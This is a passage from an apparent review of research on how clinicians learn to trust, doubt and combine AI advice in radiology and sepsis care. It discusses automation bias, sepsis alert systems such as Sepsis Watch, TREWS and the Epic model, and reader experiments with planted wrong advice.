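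The mammography radiologists could explain why some of the tool's marks were wrong, but they had no comparable explanation for why it failed to mark something. Some used the absence of a mark to settle doubts, as readers had done with the ImageChecker. One said that she sometimes wanted an extra picture because of a slight asymmetry, but felt she could skip it if the tool had marked nothing. She called her own reasons "very subjective". Anichini and colleagues argue that radiologists treat the tool as more objective than a suspicion they cannot put into words. Trusting the tool over such a suspicion may be a mistake, because the suspicion can be based on information the tool never receives, such as how the breast feels or what the patient has said. It may also spare many women an unnecessary picture. The researchers did not follow the patients, so they could not say which outcome was more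 common.

Some trainees tried to protect their own judgement from the chest X-ray tool, which showed its verdict in red or green as soon as the image opened. They looked away and closed its window until they had read the X-ray themselves. Second readers in British breast screening had avoided their colleagues' notes for the same reason. Anichini and colleagues prefer the term "vision work" to "professional vision", partly because such habits can be particular to one person or department and not yet settled across the profession. The distinction is useful because a radiologist may have worked out alone how to use a new tool, whereas she is answerable to colleagues everywhere for how she reads an X-ray.

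### Months and years of use

Researchers know little about how these habits change over the years. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) included 67 studies of hospital systems that reported how long the system had been in use, and excluded another 196 papers that did not. The 67 studies covered 70 points in time, of which 33 fell within the first six months of use and only ten came after five years. None was designed to track changes over time.

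Few of these systems resembled a scan-reading tool. The most common kind interrupted doctors with warnings about medicines, and only 13 studies examined systems that relied purely on AI. Just two of the systems read images, both chest X-rays, and researchers studied both within six months of their introduction.

Newton and colleagues found that clinicians' concerns changed over the years, but their review cannot show whether clinicians used a system more or less, because it recorded what helped or hindered use, not the amount of use. In the first six months, clinicians complained about a lack of transparency and support. Between seven and 12 months, they more often had the skills to use the system, but they also began to doubt the data behind its recommendations. Studies from the second to the fifth year often described clinicians who combined the advice with their own judgement and rejected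 it when the two did not match. After five years, researchers also reported workarounds for a system's limitations.

This is weak evidence that clinicians judge a system's limitations more accurately as they get used to it, though Newton and colleagues take it as support for that idea. The early and late studies covered different systems and people, and the late studies they cite on this point were about advice on insulin, antibiotics and chemotherapy. Hospitals may also have abandoned the worst systems before anyone could study them in their fifth year. And clinicians who reject more advice are not necessarily better at rejecting bad advice.

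Records of individual decisions could show more than interviews. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) recorded how often eight readers at two NHS organisations agreed with AI chest X-ray tools. In each of ten sessions over three months, each reader accepted or rejected the AI results for 18 old X-rays. At one site, agreement began at about 72% and did not change significantly. At the other, it rose from about 70% to just over 80%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

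Luis and colleagues describe this rise in their abstract as a sign of growing automation bias, but concede in the body of the paper that it could equally be a sign of learning, because they had no correct diagnoses to compare with the readers' decisions. Readers will agree with a tool more often if they discover that it is usually right, but also if they stop checking its results. With the correct diagnoses, the researchers could have seen whether readers accepted only more of the tool's right results or more of its wrong ones too.

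The difference between the sites may also have had little to do with the tools. At the site where agreement rose, the readers were senior trainees who fitted the sessions around clinical work and on-call duties, while those at the other site were experienced radiographers with time set aside. Each site had only four readers. Of the four trainees, one agreed more over time and another less, and no single reader's change was large enough to rule out chance.

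Other records have the same gap. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that 33 users of a system in Moscow agreed with it in 79.2% of 8,406 responses, but a single overall rate cannot show whether they learned anything. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* reports that in the first three years after one hospital introduced an AI system, the yearly share of modified nodule diagnoses was 7.2%, 8.4% and 6.1%, with no significant trend. These figures could come from readers who learned all they could in the first few weeks or from readers who never learned anything.

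Meanwhile, the tool may change. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* describes a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Its measured sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9% between two checks, and the share of scans it failed to process fell from 13 of 59 to 6 of 46. With so few scans, chance could explain both changes. But if they were real, a radiologist who had learned the program's weaknesses before it improved would have trusted it too little afterward.

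The staff change too. When the researchers surveyed that program's users again six months later, only nine of 40 radiologists took part. Of the rest, some were on leave, some had left the hospital, and others had hardly used the program. Newton and colleagues found no study of how new staff learn a system that their colleagues already know.

### Trust without a test

New users can ask their colleagues about a tool. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all with some experience of AI. Ten said that colleagues' opinions influenced their trust in a tool, and 16 said that the institution behind it did. What a radiologist knows about a tool may therefore be partly second-hand. This helps if colleagues tell her about misses she has not seen herself, but they can just as easily give her a false sense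 of security.

Most of these radiologists were optimistic about AI, though they often praised it for what it might do in future. Three would tolerate some false alarms if they could check them quickly and the tool caught things a person might miss. Seven worried about becoming too dependent on AI, but mostly saw this as a future danger. One thought AI would instead keep radiologists alert, because they would want to catch its mistakes.

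Radiologists in Sweden are also often confident that they can judge AI results. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, surveyed 105 Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, and 47 replied. Almost half of the 47 had never used AI at work, but two thirds thought they were competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct. Yet more than half of those who had used AI in screening said they had not received enough information to check its accuracy, or were unsure whether they had.

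These answers may be compatible, because a radiologist can judge a marked spot from the image alone but needs the tool's track record to decide how much an unmarked mammogram should reassure her. One respondent trusted AI on easy cases but much less when the breast tissue was difficult to assess. That would have been a sound rule for the ImageChecker, which tended to miss the cancers that readers also missed. The survey found no relation between trust in AI and experience of using it, but with 47 respondents it could have detected only a fairly strong one.

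Radiologists tend to see over-reliance as a problem for other people. Swedish respondents thought that inexperienced colleagues were most at risk, and a Thai radiologist said the same of new graduates. They may be right about beginners. Del Gaizo and colleagues report that only four of the 65 American radiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly when the program found no bleeding, but warn against taking that figure as a measure of behaviour. Few professionals like to admit to carelessness, and others may not know that a tool has influenced them. The PROMAM readers, for example, understood the program's accuracy better than its effect on their decisions.

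The same caution applies to what radiologists say about a tool's weaknesses, because none of these interview and survey studies tested whether readers could predict its errors. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong did not show their participants any AI results, so the radiologists described from memory what they had learned. Researchers could test such predictions fairly simply by giving readers scans with known diagnoses, asking them what the tool would mark and miss, and comparing their answers with its actual output. The British consultant's warning about blood vessels and airways would be a good claim to start with, because it is specific about where the program should fail.

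## Sepsis alerts: learning a system when there is no image to check

A computer model calculates a sepsis alert from many measurements in the patient's record, so a doctor who doubts the alert can't check a marked spot the way a radiologist can when she doubts a prompt. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment improves the chances of survival, but the first signs resemble those of other illnesses, and experts who review the same case often disagree about whether it is sepsis.

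### How an alert reaches a doctor

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had tried another warning system before it built Sepsis Watch. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the old system produced more than 100 pop-up messages a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. The hospital therefore decided to have a nurse screen the new system's alerts and phone the doctor.

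Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Every hour, a neural network calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within four hours. It uses fixed facts about the patient, such as age and earlier illnesses, and changing ones, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and medicines. A separate program checks every five minutes which patients already meet the criteria. A tablet shows those patients on black cards and patients with a risk score above 0.6 on red ones. On an average day there were about 14 black cards and seven red ones.

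The tablet belonged to the rapid response team, nurses who help with deteriorating patients all over the hospital. For every black or red card, the nurse on duty had to call the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse then checked that the patient got the recommended tests and medicines on time.

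The score is easy to misread. Someone who took 60% as a probability would expect at least three in five patients on red cards to develop sepsis, but Sendak and colleagues put the figure at one in five. Hospital leaders had chosen the threshold partly so that one nurse could handle the alerts. In a one-page sheet modelled on medicine labels, the developers warned staff that the model gives no reasons for a high score.

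### Getting an alert believed

The nurses had to call senior doctors, often strangers, about patients they had never seen. One of them remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, a reprint of an earlier magazine article).

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. The nurses had learned to avoid calling just before a change of shift and to discuss several patients in one call. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. They also read the patient's chart before calling, which the designers had not planned. One nurse would show that she had looked into the case herself by mentioning the patient's cough and the tests the doctor had already ordered, then asking whether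 the doctor was thinking of sepsis.

Reading the chart was the nurses' closest equivalent to looking at a marked spot on an image, but it was a weaker check. Much of the chart consists of measurements the model has already used, so a fast pulse recorded there is not independent evidence. The emergency staff's written notes were more useful, and one nurse said she relied on them most. Nurses also sometimes waited for more information to appear in the chart before they felt confident enough to call, which used up some of the early warning the model was supposed to provide.

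Elish and Watkins, two social scientists who studied the project, call the nurses' efforts repair work. They use the term more broadly than the sociologists who watched readers make sense of the ImageChecker's prompts. Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, which summarizes their findings, applies it to the hospital's social order, which the new system had disturbed by having nurses raise diagnoses with senior doctors. The nurses did both kinds of repair. When a physician asked why a patient who didn't look septic had a high score, the model gave the nurse no explanation, so she could offer only what she had found in the chart.

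The nurse watching the alerts also had little power to insist that a physician act on them. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that she did not argue with physicians who were not worried about sepsis, because they knew the patient and she was looking at a screen. Her deference was reasonable, but it meant a physician could dismiss a correct alert as easily as a false one.

### Nurses and physicians see different cases

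The nurses thought Sepsis Watch was accurate, but the physicians were less sure, perhaps because the two groups saw different samples of its results. A nurse based in intensive care said many patients who arrived there from the emergency department had already appeared on Sepsis Watch. Patients with false alerts were less likely to need intensive care, so she would have met fewer of them. The project team also sent the nurses figures on the program's success. But the physicians took a call about every false alert, and they learned nothing new from many of their calls.

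One physician noticed that whenever they ordered blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour later. The physician concluded that the model gave blood cultures too much weight. This theory is plausible because the developers deliberately included doctors' own actions, such as giving antibiotics, among the inputs. Doing so made the model more accurate, but it also means that some alerts partly reflect a suspicion the doctor already has, so a doctor who treats such an alert as a second opinion counts that suspicion twice.

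Physicians also noticed missed cases. One physician had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Sepsis develops within hours, so a doctor can discover a missed case much sooner than a radiologist can discover an overlooked cancer. But the physicians did not see the tablet, so they could not tell whether a missing call meant that the model had given a low score, that the nurse was still reading the chart, or that the nurse had been unable to get through. They therefore learned the error pattern of the model and the nurses together.

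That pattern changes with the nurses' instructions. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Physicians would have received fewer useless calls even if the model hadn't changed. At another hospital system, nurses decide which alerts to pass on to physicians. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports that they pass on about 55%. Physicians there may therefore think the model is more accurate than it is.

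Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted Sepsis Watch too much at first and then "re-calibrated over time". But they give no figures on which alerts staff accepted, and staff may just have become more sceptical of all alerts. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped to design the system.

It is also unclear how much the model itself contributed to patients' care. One physician reported being more alert to sepsis at the thought of the Sepsis Watch nurses upstairs, looking down. Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the full report, writes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether such reminders, more than the alerts, explained the improvement that managers described. Hao's article cites staff who believed that deaths had fallen dramatically, but this evidence was anecdotal. The figures Sendak and colleagues published come from before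 the launch, when 51% of sepsis patients in the emergency department received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, cites some of these figures as if they showed an improvement.

### TREWS: waiting until there is something to check

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It alerts clinicians in the patient's electronic record and prompts the doctor to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until there is more information. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiences of 13 physicians and seven nurses at a community hospital who had used TREWS for at least six months.

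TREWS offers a partial explanation of each alert. It lists the measurements it used and puts a star beside the most important. The software works out importance by replacing one measurement at a time with the average for all patients and calculating the risk again:

importance = size of the change in predicted risk when the average replaces the patient's value

Like a heat map, a star shows what affected the score but not why. The clinicians rarely had time to explore such features. Most could not explain how the model differed from the simple rules of the hospital's old alert, and some wrongly believed that the model only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits.

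The clinicians did not think this mattered much. They said they had learned to understand TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient, and that they also trusted it because colleagues recommended it or because they had read about how researchers tested it. They misunderstood parts of how it worked, but a clinician can know when a system tends to be right without knowing how it calculates. As in the interviews with radiologists, nobody tested whether these clinicians knew when the system tended to be right.

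Clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and made the diagnosis themselves. One emergency physician pointed out that it couldn't help with things it had no data on, such as the patient's appearance. Clinicians could check an alert by examining the patient, as they would check a marked spot on an image by looking at it. To support this, the designers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before giving an alert, as clinicians had asked. Doctors could then confirm that something was wrong, but the warning came later, when they were more likely to have noticed the problem themselves.

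When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested trial evidence, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed an alert.

At five hospitals over two years, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts and identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, an unusually high share, and confirmed 38% of those. The 38% reflects clinicians' agreement with the system as well as its accuracy, because they had seen the alerts before judging them.

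Adams and colleagues, from the same research group, then examined patient outcomes. Physician's Weekly reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and that the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in hospital when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7% in relative terms, which implies a death rate of about 14.3% instead of 17.6%.

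This study is weak evidence that TREWS alerts saved lives, although Scientific American described the program as having demonstrated its value. All the patients had an alert, so the study compares fast and slow responses to TREWS, not care with and without it. The researchers also did not randomize which alerts clinicians confirmed quickly. Doctors probably respond fastest when sepsis is obvious. If obvious cases are easier to treat, the study overstates the benefit of a quick response, and if they are more severe, it understates that benefit. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only to the extent that the records capture them.

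### The Epic model: many alerts and many misses

Duke and Johns Hopkins built sepsis models for their own hospitals, but hundreds of other American hospitals got one from Epic, the company that supplied their electronic records. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) cites validation results from hospitals in Colorado, where the area under the Epic model's ROC curve was between 0.76 and 0.88. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area of only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

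At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. For every 1,000 stays, the results were roughly these:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| All stays | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

A clinician would see about seven false alerts for every correct one, so she would soon learn to doubt the alerts. The table also shows that the absence of an alert should reassure her only a little, because it lowers the chance that a patient has sepsis from 6.6% to just 5.4%.

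Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. University of Illinois Health was still using the first version in autumn 2023, when Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses there. All five who saw alerts once a day or less liked the system. Of the five who saw them more often, one was positive, two were neutral and two were negative. Frequent users may have learned that the alerts were poor or become tired of interruptions. Ten people are too few to show that the frequency of alerts affected their opinions.

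Clinicians dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, but they also dismissed alerts about patients who were already being evaluated for sepsis or were under another team's care. They may have thought the second kind were correct, so a high dismissal rate is poor evidence of distrust or under-reliance. Users could not reopen an alert after closing it, which made it hard to learn from. Nurses and doctors also had trouble discussing an alert when neither could find out what had caused it.

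### Advice about treatment in intensive care

After diagnosing sepsis, doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues had 24 intensive-care clinicians make such decisions with advice from an AI system. The clinicians sometimes ignored or trusted the advice as a whole, but they often negotiated, following one part of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying another. These mixed responses don't fit well into a simple division between following and overriding advice.

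In a follow-up, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive-care teams and then gave 25 physicians four difficult cases each, three with AI information and one without. The software found the 100 most similar patients in old hospital records. Depending on the version, it showed what was unusual about the case, what earlier doctors had done, how similar patients had fared, or a recommended treatment.

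Just mentioning a treatment could change a physician's thinking. In one case, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) mentioned on screen considered giving them, and nine of the 12 did so. Only one of the six physicians without AI information considered them. In another case, the software showed a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason for caution with fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for further evidence, decided that the old problem had resolved, and felt able to give more fluid. The information helped them reach a firm decision, even though it had seemed to support the opposite one.

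Physicians also found reasons for surprising output. One was puzzled that similar patients had done best without fluids or vasopressors, then reasoned that a sedative might be causing this patient's low blood pressure. That could be correct, but the software had only compared records, without testing whether the sedative was the cause.

Others read too much into the comparisons. One physician took the outcomes of the 100 similar patients as a sign that giving diuretics was "the way to go". But doctors had chosen which of those patients received diuretics, perhaps because they were already recovering, so the outcomes may not reflect the effect of the drugs. The TREWS outcome study has the same problem, but here a physician faced it while making a decision. The researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, and each physician used the software for only a few cases, so the study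 shows how AI information can influence reasoning but not whether physicians learn to use it well.

When physicians were uncertain, they often gave a small amount of fluid and watched what happened. One said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." Doctors can learn about a patient this way, but treating the patient makes it harder to tell whether a prediction was right.

### When treatment hides a correct prediction

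A doctor may respond to a sepsis alert with antibiotics that prevent the sepsis the model predicted, which makes the alert look false. A prompt on a mammogram, by contrast, doesn't change what is in the breast.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. The doctor treats the 50 patients who worry her most, including 30 of the 40, and treatment prevents sepsis in 15 of those 30.

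| Doctor's response | Alerts | Would develop sepsis if untreated | Actually develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats at once | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Dismisses the alert | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 25 |

The model was right about 40 patients, but the doctor sees only 25 cases of sepsis. Of the 50 patients she treated, 35 do not develop it. Her treatment prevented sepsis in 15 of them, and the other 20 would not have developed it anyway, but she cannot tell from their recovery which were which. If she counts all 35 as false alarms, she will think the model was wrong about 70% of the patients she treated, when it was wrong about 40%. If she counts them all as patients she rescued, she will think it was never wrong. More effective treatment would make the model look less accurate to anyone who only counts cases of sepsis.

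The alerts she dismissed give clearer evidence, because she did not treat those patients early. This may be why the TREWS clinicians thought a dismissed alert that proved right would persuade them. But she dismissed the alerts that seemed least convincing, and only 20% of them were right, compared with 40% of all alerts. If she judged the model by the dismissed alerts, she would trust it too little.

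Records can also make false alerts look correct. There is no agreed test for sepsis, so researchers often identify it from what doctors did. Sivaraman and colleagues, for instance, counted patients as suspected cases if they had received antibiotics and had samples tested for microbes within 24 hours of each other. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with no infection, a definition like this counts the alert as correct. Sendak and colleagues warn that such feedback loops also affect the model, because developers who retrain it on newer records use outcomes that its alerts have altered.

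The best time to learn such a model's error pattern may therefore be before anyone acts on its alerts. For three months before the launch, Duke ran Sepsis Watch on live patients without sending alerts to the emergency department. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after 72 hours, when they could usually see what had happened. Doctors were still treating patients with suspected sepsis, and the reviewers had instructions to step in if a patient needed urgent help, so the outcomes were still somewhat affected. But they were a much fairer test of the model than anything staff could observe after the launch. Only a few experts who had helped design the system used it during this period, and they later trained others.

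After the launch, a hospital could get similar evidence by withholding alerts for some patients at random. Duke considered several randomised designs, but chose to compare care before and after the launch. One reason was that the same small group of trained nurses would have cared for both sets of patients, and could not have set aside what they had learned to look for by using Sepsis Watch.

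## Reader experiments: can clinicians tell good AI advice from bad?

The researchers who watched radiologists at Urbanside and interviewed nurses at Duke could not say how often clinicians were right to overrule the AI, because they seldom knew what was wrong with the patient. Experimenters can measure this because they use old cases with an agreed answer, and some of them write the wrong advice themselves. Clinicians in these experiments have accepted a good deal of wrong advice and rejected a good deal of correct advice, and which mistake was more common has depended on the experiment's design.

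### Planting wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who also look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray and a short history. Every case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI model and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

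Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label made no difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Surveys that ask clinicians how much they trust AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

Wrong advice misled many doctors under either label. About 28% of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues conclude that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice, but two cases per doctor are too few to show this. The radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses overall. If they had all had the same 50% chance of accepting each one, we would expect 25% to accept both and 25% to reject both by luck alone, which is close to the 28% observed for each.

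Each X-ray came with right advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others, so harder cases cannot explain the difference. But nobody read the X-rays without advice, and some doctors would have got them wrong anyway. Wrong advice did the most harm when the disease lay behind the heart or at the tips of the lungs, where doctors often miss things unaided. Doctors were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses, so some may have had doubts they did not act on.

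Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a BI-RADS category, the standard classification for findings in the breast, and showed them a category that an AI system had supposedly chosen. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. According to Inside Precision Medicine, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. For radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average, the figures were 82% and 45.5%.

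Experience helped, but even the experienced group was wrong on more than half of the examinations with bad suggestions. The AI had been right in the first ten cases, which gave everyone a reason to trust it. A system that was right only 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. As in the ImageChecker follow-up, readers had learned to rely on a tool that then got worse.

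### How far should a judgement move?

Clinicians can adjust their confidence in response to advice, as well as accept or reject it. A clinician who thinks a patient probably doesn't have pneumonia can become a little or a lot less sure when an AI system disagrees. Probability theory defines how much her confidence should change.

Suppose she puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% and then receives a positive AI result that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. This ratio is the result's likelihood ratio. To combine the two, she turns her 30% into odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio, and turns the answer back into a probability:

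her odds = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

new odds = 0.43 × 4 = 1.71

new probability = 1.71 / (1 + 1.71) = 63%

If she is wary of the AI, she may give its result less weight than it deserves. Statisticians measure weight on a logarithmic scale, so giving the result half weight means multiplying her odds by 2, the square root of 4, instead of by 4. Her estimate is then 46%.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, set out to measure the weights that radiologists really use, and revised their analysis most recently in August 2026. They model a radiologist's judgement like this:

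log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI result) + d × log(her own odds)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect. If b is larger, she gives it too much.

The 227 radiologists in the experiment read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and used a slider to say how likely each abnormality was. Sometimes they also saw the patient's history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without it, so the researchers could measure how much it changed each estimate. Accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

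By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between those predictions and their own shrank by 18%, but Agarwal and colleagues found no significant improvement in average accuracy. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI never received, did make the radiologists more accurate.

The average combined gains on some cases with losses on others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. They also did worse on cases where, without the AI, they would have been confident that no abnormality was present.

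The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own opinion. With those weights, the clinician who starts at 30% moves only to about 40% when she should move to 63%. But giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why some judgements got worse, because a person who moves in the right direction and stops short is still closer to the right answer than where she started. The radiologists must also have been making another mistake.

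### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model that fitted the data best, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, which it wasn't, because both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose the likelihood ratio of 4 comes from a tool that marks 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. The radiologist has estimated a 30% chance of pneumonia because she noticed a hazy patch. The tool responds to hazy patches too, and among patients who have one like this, it marks 90% of those with pneumonia and 75% of those without. For her patient, the mark has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so she should raise her estimate to 34%. If she treats the mark as an independent second opinion, she counts the patch twice and raises her estimate to 63%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at about 40%, because giving the AI too little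 weight partly cancels the double counting.

In other cases, double counting moves her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of all patients have some abnormality and the AI gives this patient a 25% chance of it. On its own, that score is a reason for more suspicion. But the radiologist has seen a shadow so conspicuous that she puts the chance at 50%, and the AI usually gives a much higher figure when a sick patient has a shadow like that. Among patients with such shadows, a score of 25% is twice as common in the healthy as in the sick, so she should lower her estimate to 33%. If she only compares the 25% with the usual 10%, she raises her estimate instead, to 75% at full weight or 57% at the estimated weight.

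This would explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent points a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction increased her average error by about 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

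The weights are less certain than the harm, which is visible in the raw data. The researchers could not observe what a radiologist had noticed on an X-ray, so they inferred it from the probabilities she gave without the AI. The weight on the AI was 0.53 instead of 0.26 in a version of the model that allowed for overlap between her opinion and the AI's, but that version fitted the data less well.

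Without calculating a likelihood ratio, a radiologist can ask whether the tool would have responded to the feature she has already seen. Some PROMAM readers did this when they guessed which harmless features the program would mark and then ignored the prompts they had expected, which have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The physician at Duke who noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to set off a sepsis alert could discount the alert for the same reason. Knowing how a system tends to respond therefore helps clinicians recognize which results add information, even if they don't know where the system is wrong.

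### Who gains from advice

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the radiologists in the same experiment. They looked for groups that benefit most from AI, such as beginners or weak readers, because hospitals might hope to give the tools to them. Some radiologists became more accurate with the AI and others less accurate, but years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would improve.

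Readers' accuracy without the AI did not predict how much they gained from it either. The weakest readers seemed to gain the most, but luck can produce such a pattern, as it may have done for the ImageChecker's best readers. Yu and colleagues therefore measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by almost 17 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists could not consistently tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

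Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, qualifies their finding about skill. He reanalysed all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time and 90% sure on average scores perfectly. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched it better gained more from the AI. Once he took confidence into account, less accurate radiologists also gained more. This makes sense because clinicians who recognise when their own judgement is shaky can look for help in those cases.

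The effects are small, however. Martin scored 15 findings as right or wrong, and average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Radiologists who differed by a typical amount in either trait differed in improvement by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The link between confidence and improvement was not significant under another measure of how well confidence matched accuracy.

Dratsch and colleagues found that experience protected radiologists from wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues found that it did not predict who benefited from AI help. Both can be true if experienced readers resist all advice more, including good advice. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) show how this might work in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*. They asked 33 ophthalmologists to diagnose 154 retinal photographs covering 21 conditions. The doctors first gave their own diagnosis,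 then saw the AI's five most likely diagnoses, its five most likely signs of disease and a heat map, and could change their answer.

When their first diagnosis conflicted with the AI's top suggestion, trainees changed it 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. Trainees' accuracy rose from 51.5% to 75.5%, and every group finished between 72% and 76%. These accuracy figures do not support the conclusion that experts showed better judgement by deferring less often.

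Across all groups, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. Of the diagnoses that doctors changed, 70.4% went from wrong to right, 6.3% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. These figures imply that doctors changed about 23% of all diagnoses and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in about 1.5% of readings. Of the diagnoses they left alone, 19.5% were wrong answers that an AI suggestion might have corrected, or about 15% of all readings. Under-reliance was clearly the bigger problem, although some of those suggestions may have been far down the AI's list.

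Gaube and colleagues had found the opposite. Their doctors saw the advice before forming an opinion, and the researchers had made a quarter of it wrong. The ophthalmologists gave their own answers first, then saw advice from a real AI that was often right when they were wrong. Any of these differences could have affected the results, but we can't tell from the two studies which did.

*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), a review that pools many studies, found that junior doctors with AI were less accurate than senior doctors with AI when the analysis adjusted for scan type. Without that adjustment, seniority made no significant difference.

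### Do explanations help?

Explanations might help clinicians tell good AI advice from bad. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared two kinds. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, a local explanation highlights parts of the image, as a heat map does, while a global one shows similar images from earlier cases. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. The type of explanation affected their accuracy and their trust in the AI, even when they were not aware of it. Asking clinicians which explanations they find useful is therefore not a reliable way to choose one.

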